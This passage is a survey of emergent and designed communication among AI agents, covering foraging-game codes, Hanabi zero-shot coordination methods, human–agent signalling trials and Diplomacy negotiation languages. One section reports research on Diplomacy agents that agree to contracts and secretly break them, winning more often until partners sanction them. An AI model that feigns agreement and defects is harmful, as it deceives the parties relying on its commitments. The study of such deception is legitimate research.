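*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents in foraging games developed codes with five hallmark features of human language. The agents moved around a grid of 25 cells, saw only the cells next to them and could send one of four symbols at each step. In one game, two agents had to pick up the more valuable of two items together, although each knew the value of only one. In another, they had to collect two items in the order the items had appeared.

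The five claims rest on quite different measurements, and some are much stronger than others.

**Interchangeability** means that a speaker can understand the messages it produces. To test this, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time together, but 6.5% with their own copies. Each had learned to understand its partner's code and to speak a different one. When the researchers added games with copies to the training, both success rates were 96.8%. Training three agents together also largely solved the problem. These results are strong evidence because they depend on what the agents could do with the messages.

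**Arbitrariness** means that a symbol's meaning depends on agreement, not on its form. Learned codes have this property, since two agents could use very different codes and still cooperate. But it is easy to achieve, because even in the smallest signalling game the players can swap a and b without affecting their score.

**Displacement** is the ability to refer to things that are not here or not happening now. In the game about order, each item appeared at one of six moments while the agents stood still. The agents could exchange messages only later, when they were next to each other. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess from an agent's messages when and where an item had appeared, and it did better than chance. They compare the messages to adverbs of time.

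Even a code that distinguished only "early" from "late" would let the classifier beat chance, picking the right moment out of six a third of the time, twice as often as guessing. The agents' success is more convincing, because groups of three collected the items in the right order about 97% of the time, and "early" and "late" alone wouldn't always tell them which of two early items came first. The agents therefore probably shared information about past events, but they might have told each other "take mine first" instead of reporting a time. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to move messages into situations where a report and an instruction would lead to different actions. Either way, the events were real and already over, whereas Pandemic players also talk about events that may never happen.

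**Cultural transmission** usually means passing a language to new learners. The researchers arranged fifteen agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours. When training also included games with copies of themselves, agents farther apart on the ring had gradually less similar codes and were less successful together, which resembles a chain of dialects. However, all fifteen agents learned at the same time, and none learned an existing code from an older generation.

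The evidence for compositionality is topographic similarity, which generally rose as the population grew. But when agents also trained with copies of themselves, a population of two scored highest. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a pair may have overfitted to each other, so a high score is weak evidence that a code is language-like.

### Redundancy instead of repair

Human speakers also expect to be misheard. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) distinguishes two ways to deal with this. In explicit repair, somebody asks a question such as "Is it the blue one?" In implicit repair, the speaker words the message so that nobody needs to ask.

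In one study of implicit repair, researchers hid symbols at random. A sender received a photograph and sent ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and a receiver had to pick out the photograph from many candidates. The receiver could detect which symbols were missing, but the sender never got this information.

With 4,096 candidate photographs and no missing symbols, agents succeeded 97% of the time whether or not they had trained with noise. When each symbol had a 50% chance of going missing, agents that had trained with the same amount of noise succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 6% for agents that had trained without it. For the agents trained without noise, losing one of the ten symbols was enough to cut accuracy to about 75%. Senders trained with noise had clearly learned to spread the same information over several symbols. They had plenty of room to do this because there were about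 ten trillion possible messages for roughly a million photographs.

This is useful, but calling it "repair" overstates what it does, because the receiver couldn't say that it had missed something and the sender couldn't correct a mistake. Players in the Pandemic games seldom missed a word, but they did misunderstand rules and plans, and repeating these in the same terms might not have helped. Patrick, for example, found out how Michael's ability worked by asking about it.

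Vital and colleagues mention an earlier system in which the listener could respond, but only with one of two symbols after each symbol of the message. They suggest combining their method with real follow-up questions, so that agents would learn when clarification was worth another round. Kottur and colleagues' questioner asked about the object rather than about anything the answerer had said.

### Whether a code is useful outside its own game

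A direct way to compare the expressive power of two codes is to test them on tasks they did not develop for. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* does this by having pairs trained on one game play another without further training. The table gives the percentage of pictures that students classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Game in the test | Trained on single objects | Trained on sets, same pictures for both | Trained on sets, different pictures |
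|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 98 | 91 | 83 |
| Sets, same pictures | 56 | 90 | 83 |
| Sets, different pictures | 50 | 90 | 82 |

Agents that could describe sets could also describe single objects, but the reverse was not true. The test measured the agents as well as their code, because neither the teacher nor the student had a chance to adjust. Guo and colleagues had avoided this problem in their 2020 experiment by training new listeners on each code, and also found that the code from the more demanding game was more useful.

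Guo et al. (2022), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages Is a Trade-Off Between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, measured how well codes worked across different games. They found that expressivity depended on a trade-off between how complex the context was and how unpredictable it was, so a harder game doesn't always produce a more expressive code. Agents also often used fewer distinct messages than there were inputs, so some inputs shared a message. Changing the agents' training objective reduced this problem.

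All these tests still involve describing things. A broader comparison uses human language itself. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, proposed a benchmark that measures whether practice on a learned code helps a language model to learn human languages. It works in three steps:

1. Train a small language model, with about 60 million parameters, on 15 million symbols of messages from the agents.
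2. Continue training it on a limited amount of text, 2 million symbols, in a human language.
3. Measure how well it predicts more text in that language, and average the results over several languages.

The benchmark treats a code as more human-like when the predictions are better. An older measure of this kind needed agents that looked at pictures with captions, but this one can take messages from any game. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) looked for the experimental settings whose codes scored best on the benchmark. To save time, the search used only Danish, because results for Danish had closely matched those for the full set of languages (R² above 0.95).

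The benchmark can detect statistical patterns that learned codes share with human languages, such as how often symbols recur and which ones follow each other. It doesn't show whether the messages mean anything, because the language model receives only the messages, not the situations in which agents sent them. Randomly reassigning the messages to different situations would make the code useless, or at least far less orderly, but would not change its score. A good score is therefore evidence only about the code's form, and it has to be combined with tests like those of Guo and colleagues to support any conclusion about what the agents can say.

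### People who have to invent a code

English is a demanding standard for a code that two agents have just invented. A fairer comparison is with the codes people invent when an experimenter stops them from using any language they know.

In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (2005), Bruno Galantucci had pairs of people play a cooperative video game in which they had to coordinate their movements between virtual rooms. They could communicate only through a drawing pad that distorted their pen strokes, so letters and ordinary pictures didn't work. Most pairs still developed a set of signs within hours.

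In *The Emergence of Simple Languages in an Experimental Coordination Game* (2007), Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien gave pairs of people a few letters for naming geometric figures and charged them for every letter they sent. Codes with a separate part for each feature of a figure were particularly helpful when new figures kept appearing.

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith studied how an artificial language changes as it passes from one person to the next. Each participant learned made-up words for some of 27 moving coloured shapes and then had to name all of them. The answers became the next participant's lesson. The languages became easier to learn over time because one word came to stand for many different things. When the researchers removed duplicate words from each lesson, the words instead developed separate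 parts for colour, shape and movement.

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, explain the compositional structure of human language by two opposing pressures. A language has to be simple enough to learn, and it has to distinguish the things people want to talk about. With only the pressure for simplicity, a language would shrink to a single symbol. Combining reusable parts is a good compromise between the two pressures. They also cite experiments in which adults learned compositional languages faster, and in which larger groups created more compositional languages than smaller ones.

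Artificial agents usually need a code that distinguishes things, but there is little pressure for it to be easy to learn, because a network can practise for as long as the experimenter likes. In the 2019 study of message length, agents trained on about 1.3 billion examples (2,500 × 100 × 5,120). The foraging agents needed around a billion steps to learn the game about order. People in a laboratory can't memorise signals on that scale, so they have much more to gain from a systematic code. Rita and colleagues replaced listeners before they had time to learn a code's quirks, which may have helped for a similar reason.

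People also have the advantage of already speaking a language, knowing what a message is for and being able to guess what a partner is likely to mean. These experiments therefore show how people with language make a new code, and are weaker evidence about how language began. The tasks are also fairly simple, mostly naming things or places. We can't tell from them whether participants would soon invent a sign for "if", although it seems likely that they would if they needed one.

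### Learned codes and the needs of Pandemic players

The table compares the ways Pandemic players use language with the best evidence that agents can use their own learned codes in the same ways.

| Function | Evidence in learned codes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Strong: agents describe unseen combinations of attributes (Chaabouni and colleagues) and pick out one photograph among 4,096 (Vital and colleagues) | Agreeing on a name for something unfamiliar in the middle of a game |
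| Sequence | Partial: agents share enough about two past events to collect items in the right order (Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues) | A plan that says which player does what, and when |
| Conditionals | Very little: agents can agree on a symbol for "not" when the designer supplies the operation | A message that links different future events to different actions, with a reusable "if" |
| Generalisation | Moderate: agents describe categories, and combine some concepts in ways that work for new cases (*Emergent Communication of Generalizations*) | A word like "every" that turns any category into a rule for later turns |
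| Hypotheticals | No direct evidence: the foraging agents' messages concern events that really happened | A way to show that the speaker is supposing something and not reporting it |
| Repair | Weak: agents add redundancy that protects a message against lost symbols (Vital and colleagues) | Questions about earlier messages, corrections and withdrawals |

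## Whether strangers and people can understand a learned code

Agents usually use their code with the partners they trained with. A new partner, whether another agent or a person, may find the messages meaningless or read them as the opposite of what the sender meant.

### Two pairs and one lamp

Suppose a sender sees a card that is equally likely to be red or blue. She can switch a lamp on or leave it off. Her partner sees only the lamp and has to guess the colour. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

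Two pairs of agents learn this game separately through self-play, which means they train only with copies of themselves or with fixed partners. The first pair learns to turn the lamp on for red and leave it off for blue, and the second pair learns the reverse. Each pair earns 10 points in every game. But if the first pair's sender plays with the second pair's receiver, the receiver guesses blue for every red card and red for every blue card, so they lose 10 points every time.

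Both pairs had perfect scores in training, so neither could have noticed the problem there. The code a pair learns depends on chance events early on. If both codes are equally likely, two strangers average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 points, the same as if they ignored the lamp and guessed.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, ran a version of this game with a cat and a dog. When they paired agents from ten separate self-play runs, about half the pairings earned 10 points and the rest lost 10. The sender could also choose a safer option, giving up 5 points to remove a barrier and let her partner see the animal. The equivalent in the card game is giving up 5 points to turn the card over, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner. Self-play agents have no reason to do this, because using the lamp earns them 10.

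Zero-shot coordination means playing successfully with a partner never met in training. Much of the research on it uses the card game Hanabi.

### Why a Hanabi hint carries more than its literal content

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build a stack for each colour in order from 1, and score a point for every card they add, up to 25. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared tokens to point out all of another player's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game, normally with a score of 0.

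*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Hanabi team can give at most 27 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of every card it needs. Players therefore also have to consider why their partner chose a particular hint. If she uses a hint to point out your only red card when the team needs the red 1, you can infer that it is probably the red 1, although she told you only its colour.

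A move called the finesse goes further and gets two successful plays from one hint. Ann tells Cara that one of Cara's cards is a 2, and Cara will wrongly assume she can play it now. Ben, whose turn comes before Cara's, can see that it is the red 2 and that nobody has played the red 1. He concludes that Ann must have seen the red 1 in his hand, so he plays his newest card, and Cara can then play her 2.

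Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players gain from hints beyond their literal content. They calculated each played card's probability of failing, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. In 425 games from a public website, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. For pairs of simple rule-based agents, the difference was −0.6 points. The human figure may be high because the site's community publishes a system of conventions. A gap can also arise without an agreed convention if players tend to hint at playable cards.

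### Other-play: shuffling the labels

Agents that learn to use Hanabi's hints through self-play can do extremely well with copies of themselves but poorly with other agents. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

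Their remedy, other-play, stops agents from relying on labels that a stranger might use differently. In the card game, it works like this:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Here, one can swap red and blue, both on the card and in the guess.
2. Before each training game, the algorithm gives each agent a randomly chosen relabelling, so one agent's red may be the other's blue.
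3. The agents play and learn from the reward as usual.

A lamp code now earns 10 points when the labels happen to match and loses 10 when they don't, an average of 0. Turning the card over earns 5 in both cases, so the agents learn to do that. Formally, they maximise

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, and φ is a random relabelling.

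In Hanabi, the researchers shuffled the five colours. They also tested an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

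Other-play helped a great deal, but the prediction task alone helped slightly more, so the top score isn't due to other-play alone.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These scores count the cards played even in games where they lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so doing well with other machines did not guarantee doing well with people.

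Other-play agents give up any code that treats interchangeable labels differently. A self-play pair could use red hints for "play your first card", blue hints for "play your second", and so on. When all five colours are available, the choice of colour can carry log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits on top of its literal content. Losing this option barely reduced performance in Hanabi, where the agents had other ways to cooperate. But in the smallest signalling game, the two signals are interchangeable, so under other-play a perfect code averages ½, the same as having no channel.

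Other-play does not remove every arbitrary convention. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours did not affect this convention because it treated them all alike.

Other-play can also fail when a game is only slightly uneven. Suppose a right guess earns 11 points for red and 10 for blue, and lighting the lamp loses 0.01 points. No relabelling leaves this game unchanged, so other-play has no labels it can shuffle. Both lamp codes earn 10.495 points on average, and separately trained pairs can again learn opposite codes.

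### Off-belief learning: starting from literal evidence

Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of relabellings. It controls what an agent may infer from its partner's actions:

1. The designer starts with a policy that chooses actions at random.
2. When an agent sees what its partner has done, it works out what is likely to be true if the random policy had made that choice. A random sender lights the lamp equally often for red and blue, so the lamp is no evidence of the colour. A card that is face up and red is red, whoever turned it over.
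3. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result, assuming that both players will act well from then on and will interpret actions in the same way.
4. The resulting policy is level 1. The designer can put it in place of the random policy and repeat the process to get level 2, and so on.

In the card game, a level 1 receiver learns nothing from the lamp, so using it earns 0 on average and the sender gives up some reward to turn the card over instead. This choice depends on the assumption about the future in step 3, because a sender who expected her partner to guess at random would have no reason to show him the card. In the cat-and-dog game, level 1 agents from separate runs all removed the barrier and earned 5 points together.

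Hu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed randomness setting, each starting policy leads to only one level 1 policy, so separate runs from the same start should reach the same policy. In Hanabi, the runs reached very nearly the same one. The table includes scores with a bot that imitated human games.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of the same kind | With the bot that imitated people |
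|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents give up useful inferences along with arbitrary ones. They can learn from a hint that a card is green, but they can't infer that their partner pointed it out because it was playable. As a result, they score about three points lower. Level 2 agents recover most of those points because they expect a partner to share useful facts, as a level 1 agent would. Fukushima and colleagues found a similar progression. Across five levels, the gap between predicted and actual failures rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points, not far below the figure for people.

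Hanabi agents can build these inferences because every hint has some literal content, whereas the lamp has none. A level 1 sender has no reason to light the lamp more often for red than for blue, so a level 2 receiver can learn nothing from it, and the same holds at every later level. By this reasoning, off-belief learning could not produce a code in a referential game whose symbols start with no meaning.

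This seriously limits conditional messages. "If yellow spreads, fly to Lima" concerns an event that hasn't happened, so the listener can't work out its meaning from the board. The players need vocabulary that they have agreed on or already share. Both remedies make agents safer partners for strangers largely by preventing the agents from inventing such vocabulary.

### People learning an agent's tokens

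People might instead learn the agents' code. In two experiments from Karten's master's thesis, *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2023), people worked with agents that had developed their own messages.

In the first, a parent had to find a lost child on a grid within 20 steps, and the child could send one token to indicate where it was. Each participant played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. Nobody told the participants what the tokens meant. One group saw the tokens on screen in an arrangement the agents had learned. Tokens close together in it tended to refer to nearby places. The other group saw the same layout with the tokens in random positions, so a token's position gave no clue to its meaning.

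After exclusions, 76 people remained. Teams with the meaningful layout averaged 12.74 steps, compared with 13.64 for the other group (p = .017). The benefit came mainly from rounds in which the person played the child and had to choose a token (13.09 steps versus 14.54). The difference was not significant when the person played the parent and had to interpret a token.

This is modest evidence that people can learn such a code. They chose faster with practice, especially with the meaningful layout, but Karten didn't directly observe team performance improve over the rounds. The gain may have come largely from a display that worked like a rough map. That still helps a designer, since a person who knows what one token means can guess what its neighbours mean.

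In the second experiment, each person drove a car through a junction but couldn't see the other cars, which agents controlled. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the screen, so people didn't have to learn the code. The experiment tested how often the agents should send messages. People got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when the agents sent messages at every step, 80.1% when they sent about half as many, and 79.1% when they sent about 30% as many. The difference was statistically significant (p = .026), but the test treated 2,408 rounds from 126 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

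### Telling people the rule

A person can learn a convention much faster if someone explains it. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, had people specify a convention in ordinary language before the agents trained. A language model read the instruction and a short description of the situation, and estimated how well each possible action fitted. The agent then chose the action with the highest value of

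Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q(a) is the reward it expects from action a, p(a) is the language model's probability for that action, and λ sets how strongly the instruction counts.

The first test used a game with five balls, some of which add a point while the rest subtract one. Alice can see the values and says a number. Bob can't see them, and either picks up a ball or quits. Each ball he picks up goes back and subtracts a point from then on. With ordinary learning, Bob can match any number to any ball. The researchers instructed him to select the same number as his partner, and in all ten runs he did. The agents also learned a sensible convention for quitting, which the instruction didn't mention. Alice repeats a number when no good balls are left, and Bob then quits.

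In Hanabi, the researchers trained one agent to treat colour hints as a sign that a card was playable and another to treat number hints that way. Ten people each played three games: one with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
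| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

People scored 10.9 points more with the same agents when they knew the instruction (last two rows). The training gave the agents a convention that someone could explain in a few sentences, but it was the explanation that created common ground and made the agents easier to play with. Nobody gave people a written summary of the ordinary agent's strategy, so the trial doesn't show how much one would have helped. The instruction was also fixed before training, and a player couldn't change it by talking to the agent during a game.

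### Recent tests with unfamiliar partners

Human trials are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built bots to stand in for people (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They trained the bots on more than 147,000 human games of Hanabi, then refined them with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Paired with the bots in two-player games, a level 4 off-belief agent averaged 21.04 points, an other-play agent 13.91 and a self-play agent 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, or 9.91 after reading a description of the players' conventions, though it played only 100 games. These bots follow the conventions of an experienced online community, so the ranking might differ with casual players.

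Language models bring their own assumptions about how to play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a small version of Hanabi with only one life. GPT 5.2 held a spare yellow 1, which an earlier hint had already marked as a 1, and a red 1 that the team needed. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at the 1s again, expecting GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked red 1. GPT 5.2 assumed that players give hints only about cards they will need, and chose the yellow 1. The models had followed different conventions, each of them reasonable.

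Such failures don't always make a mixed team much worse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two models scored in between, although this evidence is preliminary.

Newer models do far better when they write a program to play the game than when they choose each move themselves. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, let models write, test and revise such programs using only games between copies of the same program. They then paired programs from separate runs. On six layouts of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked V2, the best programs scored between 137 and 218, while the best earlier methods had scored between 6 and 112 with separately trained partners. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. A likely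 reason is that the models learned from similar human writing and so tend to make the same choices.

Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written description of the conventions that human Hanabi players use. The resulting programs did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. The best results, both with that bot and with Dizdarević and colleagues' stand-ins for human players, came from a hybrid that used reinforcement learning but stayed close to the moves a program would choose. The hybrid resembles Hu and Sadigh's method, with a program in place of the language model's yes-or-no answers.

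Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed games from a 2017 experiment by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played Hanabi with one or more of three rule-based agents. With all three agents, people played cards that had a 38–41% chance of failing, judged on literal evidence alone. But only 14.4% of plays failed with the best partner, compared with 34.4% with an agent that did not choose its hints by reasoning about intentions. Two people made over half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents. People seem to look for a purpose behind a hint, which works well only if the agent chose the hint for a purpose.

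### Whether a readable code has to be less efficient

Requiring that people be able to follow a code rules out some possible codes, and the best one left can't be better than the best overall. HatBot, a hand-written Hanabi program that Bard and colleagues describe, uses a code without this restriction. It works out a recommended move for each of the other players and combines the recommendations into one hint.

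In a simplified example, the possible moves are numbered 0 to 7, and HatBot recommends move 5 to Ben and move 6 to Cara. It adds the numbers to get 11, divides by 8 and uses the remainder, 3, to choose its hint. Ben can see Cara's cards, so he knows her number is 6 and works out that his is 5. Cara can see Ben's cards and works out her number the same way. Both players learn their moves from a single hint, but someone who took it at face value would miss the recommendation.

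However, the loss from choosing a readable code can be very small. In Hanabi, the agents that Hu and Sadigh instructed scored 23.78 and 23.92 with copies of themselves, compared with 23.96 for the ordinary agent. The loss may look smaller in Hanabi than it would elsewhere, because all these scores are close to the maximum of 25. In Karten's driving game, cutting messages to about 30% reduced the success rate of all-agent teams from 95.9% to 93.1% but improved the results of teams that included a person.

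Several codes may also be equally efficient, in which case choosing the readable one sacrifices no efficiency. In the earlier example with 64 plans and only 2 bits, plain instructions such as "go to Bangkok whatever happens" did as well as any other code, and a person could follow them immediately.

An arbitrary code can be easy to read. Anyone can learn "on means red" in a few seconds. HatBot's rule also fits in a few sentences, but a person would have to do the arithmetic on every hint. How hard a code is for people depends mainly on how much they have to remember and work out while they play.

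Efficiency also depends on who the partners are. In the card game, suppose a stranger shares the sender's lamp code with probability p. Using the lamp then earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, while turning the card over always earns 5. The lamp is the better choice only if p is above 75%, whether the stranger is a person or another machine.

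## Languages designed for agents

A designer can avoid much of the trouble between agents that have never played together by writing a language for them instead of leaving them to invent one. Both agents then know from the start what each message means. But they can say only what the designer thought of, and designers have differed widely in how much they let agents say.

### Directions and sightings

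In the Tiny Coop environment, two agents share a score for visiting every goal on a small grid. Williams (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in co-operative games with partial observability*, describes a version without messages. Each turn, each agent moves one square or stays put. Doors open only while an agent stands on a matching button, so one agent often has to hold a door open for the other. The version that Canaan and colleagues discussed adds direction signals.

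Suppose one agent is waiting at a closed door, and the button that opens it is three squares to its partner's left. The agent can signal "left" three times, and the partner can either obey or give the suggested move a small bonus when it compares its options. But the agent can't explain that it needs the door open, or what should happen once it is through. On one of Williams's maps, an agent has to open two doors in turn for its partner, who then lets the first agent out. An agent with direction signals has to steer its partner through this plan square by square, though people could agree on it in a sentence.

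Williams also describes a competition in which four ghosts with limited sight hunt Ms. Pac-Man through a maze. The ghosts have five kinds of message: where Ms. Pac-Man is, where she is heading, where the sender is, where the sender is heading, and where a pill is missing. Messages can arrive late, so a ghost that learns Ms. Pac-Man's position has to use her heading to help work out where she could have gone since. The designers wanted the ghosts to share information and not try to control each other, so no ghost can ask another to block an exit. Pynadath and Tambe's result implies that an ideal team wouldn't need to ask, but only if its reports were complete and arrived immediately.

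### Intent flags in Gnomes at Night

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) let people write freely to an agent, then reduced each message to one of nine "flags". They used the maze game Gnomes at Night, in which two players take turns moving a shared token towards a treasure. Each player sees a different set of walls, which block only that player's moves, and only one player can see the treasure.

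Five of the flags are moves: right, up, left, down and staying put. The other four are accept, reject, inquiry and none. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the flag, guided by six examples. In one of these, the message "Right and then down. First move should be right" gets the flag "right", which omits the move down.

The agent then chooses its move by Monte Carlo tree search, playing out many possible continuations and picking the move it explored most. If several moves tie and the human asked for one of them, the agent makes that one. If a wall blocks the move the human wants, the agent says so. If the human rejects the agent's last request, the agent records the requested move as impossible from that square and stops considering it. It usually ends its turn by asking the human to make its preferred move next.

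In the trial, 150 people played with another person, with this agent, or with the same planner without messages. Teams with the communicating agent needed fewer turns than teams with the silent one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant (p < .05). But the test treated 630 rounds as independent although each team played several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Pairs of people were more efficient than either kind of mixed team. The agent sent about 18 messages per round and its human partner about 9, while people playing with each other sent about 7 each.

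The exception was the fifth round, where a long wall on the human's side cut off the treasure. Pairs of people did far better there than teams with either agent. Chen and colleagues suspected that the players needed to agree on a longer plan than one-step flags could convey. That is plausible, though the evidence comes from only one round.

### From one step to a path

A follow-up by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, replaced the flag with a path, a list of squares that the sender would like its partner to visit. It also let players make several moves per turn. The planner adds a bonus of λ^(m−i) for reaching the i-th of m squares, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the path has three squares, the bonuses are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent gains nothing by wandering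 to collect bonuses, and it can take a shortcut to the end of the path if it finds one.

Eighteen students each played three games with each of three agents, for 54 games per agent. The agent that used whole paths succeeded in three more games than one that used single steps (5.56 percentage points) and ten more than a simple shortest-path program (18.52 points). The single-step agent used its partner's request only to break ties, so these two agents differed in more than message length. A fairer comparison comes from simulations in which both versions added a bonus. Rewarding the whole path instead of only its first square modestly shortened the average game, from 46.3 steps to 44.2.

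Some students used the paths in a way the designers had not planned, marking the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped. A person might have understood this, but the planner would have treated the marks as a request to visit those squares.

A path also can't include an alternative, which is a limitation because the sender can't see its partner's walls. A message like "Go right, or down if there's a wall" would often save a turn. The agent in the first study already had most of what it needed to send one, since its search ranked the human's possible next moves, but the channel could carry only the top move.

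In *Communicating Intent as Behaviour Trees for Decentralised Multi-Robot Coordination*, robots send each other their planned policies as behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a diagram of actions, conditions and fallbacks, so the message can include "if this fails, do that".

### Contracts in Diplomacy

In the languages described so far, a receiver could ignore any request. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) designed messages that let two agents agree on what both will do. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move their armies and fleets simultaneously. Only one player can win outright, so the game isn't cooperative, but two players can both gain by coordinating their moves.

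A contract in their system is a pair of restrictions on the next turn's moves, one for each player. One player might agree to keep its army in Ruhr out of Burgundy and to move another unit from Piedmont to Marseilles, while the other agrees to move from Brest to Gascony. The agents used two protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal:** Each pair of players has only one possible contract, a peace agreement, and it takes effect if both propose it. Peace has an exact definition: neither player may try to enter a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so.
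- **Propose-Choose:** Each player may offer every other player one contract that lists all the orders both of them will give. Each then chooses one contract from those it has made or received, and a deal takes effect if both players choose it. In the experiments, a player could also accept either of the two offers between the same pair.

To evaluate a contract, an agent simulates the next turn with the forbidden moves removed. Suppose it expects a player to choose among three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the contract rules out the first, the probabilities of the other two become 60% and 40%. The agent compares the results with what it expects without a deal, and looks for a contract that makes the product of the two players' gains large, a standard called the Nash bargaining solution. A deal that raises each player's chance of winning by 3 points (3 × 3 = 9) beats one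 that raises them by 6 and 1 (6 × 1 = 6), even though the second has the larger total.

Agents that negotiated full sets of orders won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with the same underlying strategy. Agents that negotiated only peace agreements won up to 56% more often. These contracts contain no conditions and have little need for them, because each covers a single turn in which everyone moves at once. Conditions would be more useful in a contract that covered several turns.

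Kramár and colleagues also tested agents that broke their contracts, including some they called "conditional deviators". These agents sign the same contracts as honest ones. Once a partner has agreed to a contract, a conditional deviator assumes the partner will keep it, simulates various moves of its own, and makes the best one whether or not the contract allows it. The name refers to this reasoning, which the agent never shares with its partner, rather than to conditional messages. Conditional deviators won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

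The remedy, also conditional, was to use "sanctioning" agents. These kept their own contracts, but if a partner broke one, they spent the rest of the game trying to lower that partner's chance of winning as well as raise their own. When most players did this, constant deviation no longer gave an advantage. A deviator that had tuned when to break contracts with sanctioning agents kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1–2% more often than they did. In effect, each sanctioning agent followed the rule "if you cheat me, I'll work against you", but neither protocol had a message for announcing this threat. Announcing it would have required a language with conditionals.

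### A language with its own "if"

Diplomacy already had such a language. According to Diplomacy AI - Albert's *DAIDE*, a group of programmers began the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) in January 2002 so that their programs could compete. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* sets out a language of three-letter words and brackets, with numbered levels that each include everything below them. The table shows some of these levels.

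| Level | What it adds | What a player can then say |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Peace and alliances | Let's make peace |
| 20 | Orders for particular units | Move your army from Munich to Burgundy |
| 30 | "And" and "or" | I'll support your move and you'll support mine |
| 60 | Questions and demands | Are you allied with Russia? |
| 80 | Accusations | Explain why you broke your promise |
| 90 | Future turns | Let's both stay out of the Black Sea next spring |
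| 100 | "If", "then" and "else" | If you build a fleet, I'll send mine |
| 130 | Requests for reasons | Why do you think that? |

At level 100, the word for "if" is IFF, which here has its everyday meaning and not the logician's "if and only if". A condition follows it, then THN and a message, and optionally ELS and another message. Suppose Turkey is worried that Russia will build a fleet in Sevastopol this winter. It could send:

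```
IFF (NOT (XDO ((RUS FLT SEV) BLD)))
THN (PRP (FOR (SPR 1902) (DMZ (RUS TUR) (BLA))))
ELS (INS (FOR (SPR 1902) (XDO ((TUR FLT ANK) MTO BLA))))
```

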